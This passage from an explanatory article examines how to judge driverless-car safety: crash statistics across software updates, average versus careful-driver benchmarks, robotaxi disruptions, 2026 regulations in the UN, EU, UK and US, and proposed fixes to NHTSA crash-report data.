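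Software updates are a second difficulty. Companies sometimes build confidence by adding up crash-free miles, first with a safety driver and then without one. The seminar's participants noted that the sum is valid only if the software stays the same, and that after a crash a company can always argue that the next version has fixed the cause. Restarting the count with each version is stricter but slow. Suppose a fleet normally has one crash per million miles, and an update doubles the rate. Over the next 5 million miles, the company would expect five crashes at the old rate and ten at the new one. If it investigated after ten or more, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm when the rate had not changed, but only about a 54 per cent chance of catching the doubled rate. It therefore also needs faster signals, such as near misses and tests on recorded scenes.

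Crash rates also measure little of what a car does after a collision. An assessment would have to check whether the car can detect an injured person nearby, how quickly rescuers can switch it off, and who may authorise it to move.

Automated cars can also endanger people by getting in the way. Koopman and Widen list robotaxis that dragged fallen power lines and emergency tape along a street, one that drove into wet concrete, and a group that stopped after a concert overloaded the mobile phone network. They think engineers can't analyse every effect on a city, and suggest simple rules instead. For example, a car could leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if it calculates no risk of a collision. It could also avoid a road where another robotaxi has just got stuck.

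### How safe is safe enough

Driverless cars could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles, and drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover 10 per cent of the miles but have 40 per cent of the crashes. Everyone else then crashes about 2.7 times per million miles. A driverless fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would crash 25 per cent less often than the average driver but about 12 per cent more often than the careful ones.

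Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. Comparing robotaxis with the average driver shows what happens when they replace the drivers now on the road, and researchers can calculate that average from existing records. The careful driver is closer to the standard people expect of a professional service, and a passenger who would never drive drunk gains little from a car that is only safer than a drunk driver. The choice of benchmark probably matters little for Waymo's overall record, because its 1.28 crashes per million miles in the IIHS study would easily beat both benchmarks in this example. It matters much more for a newcomer whose cars are only slightly better than average.

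A comparison with the average driver applies to a fleet over millions of miles, while a comparison with a careful driver is also useful for judging a single decision, such as how fast to pass a school when children are arriving. Waymo's cars can have far fewer crashes than people and still drive less carefully than such a driver would on a particular street, which is why NHTSA is examining the Santa Monica crash. A strict threshold would also delay deployment, causing the harm that RAND modelled.

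### The rules at the end of 2026

The United Nations has chosen the stricter benchmark. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reported that the January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

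Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, prove that their simulations are credible, monitor their cars after launch and fit a data recorder, according to UN News (2026). The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits software that faces endlessly varied situations, but regulators will need the expertise to judge the companies' arguments.

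Reports differ on when the UN's rules for fully autonomous vehicles take effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026, and The Straits Times gave January 2027. The later date better fits the UN's procedure for binding regulations, which gives governments time to object before a regulation takes effect.

A 2022 EU regulation already covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that authorities can retest cars taken from production under a wide range of conditions, and that manufacturers must report on the safety of their vehicles in use. The EU's AI Act applies to cars indirectly, through requirements for high-risk AI that the European Commission has to write into the vehicle rules.

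Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety improves overall. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically weighed whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA requested public comments on the UN's draft. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) highlights the draft's use of a safety case instead of a single performance measure.

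### The data IIHS wants

Whatever the threshold, regulators need to know how each fleet performs. Teoh and colleagues read crash accounts by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA fixed part of the problem on 16 June 2025, when its Standing General Order began using minimum levels of property damage close to those for police reports, which should remove many trivial scrapes from the data. The researchers propose further changes.

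| Problem in the federal data | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Companies file several reports on one crash | Mark the most complete and recent one |
| Companies black out accounts, sometimes entirely | Give guidance, and forbid blacking out a whole account |
| "Minor damage" can mean many things | Use standard codes, such as a scratched bumper or broken glass |
| Reports show only whether automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash | Record who or what was driving just before impact |
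| One category covers remote staff who drive the car and those who only advise it | Define and record them separately |
| Injury categories differ from those of the police | Use the police scale |
| Companies don't have to report mileage | Require monthly mileage by place, split into driverless and supervised driving |

They also want states to record the exact location of every police-reported crash, so that researchers can compare a fleet with human drivers on the same streets.

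Requiring companies to report mileage would do the most good, because it would let researchers calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. The wheelchair problem would still be hard to detect, because the proposals do not include a code for wheelchair users and police records often fail to identify scooters and similar devices. NHTSA could add such a code cheaply, but only the companies could count how many wheelchair users their cars pass safely.
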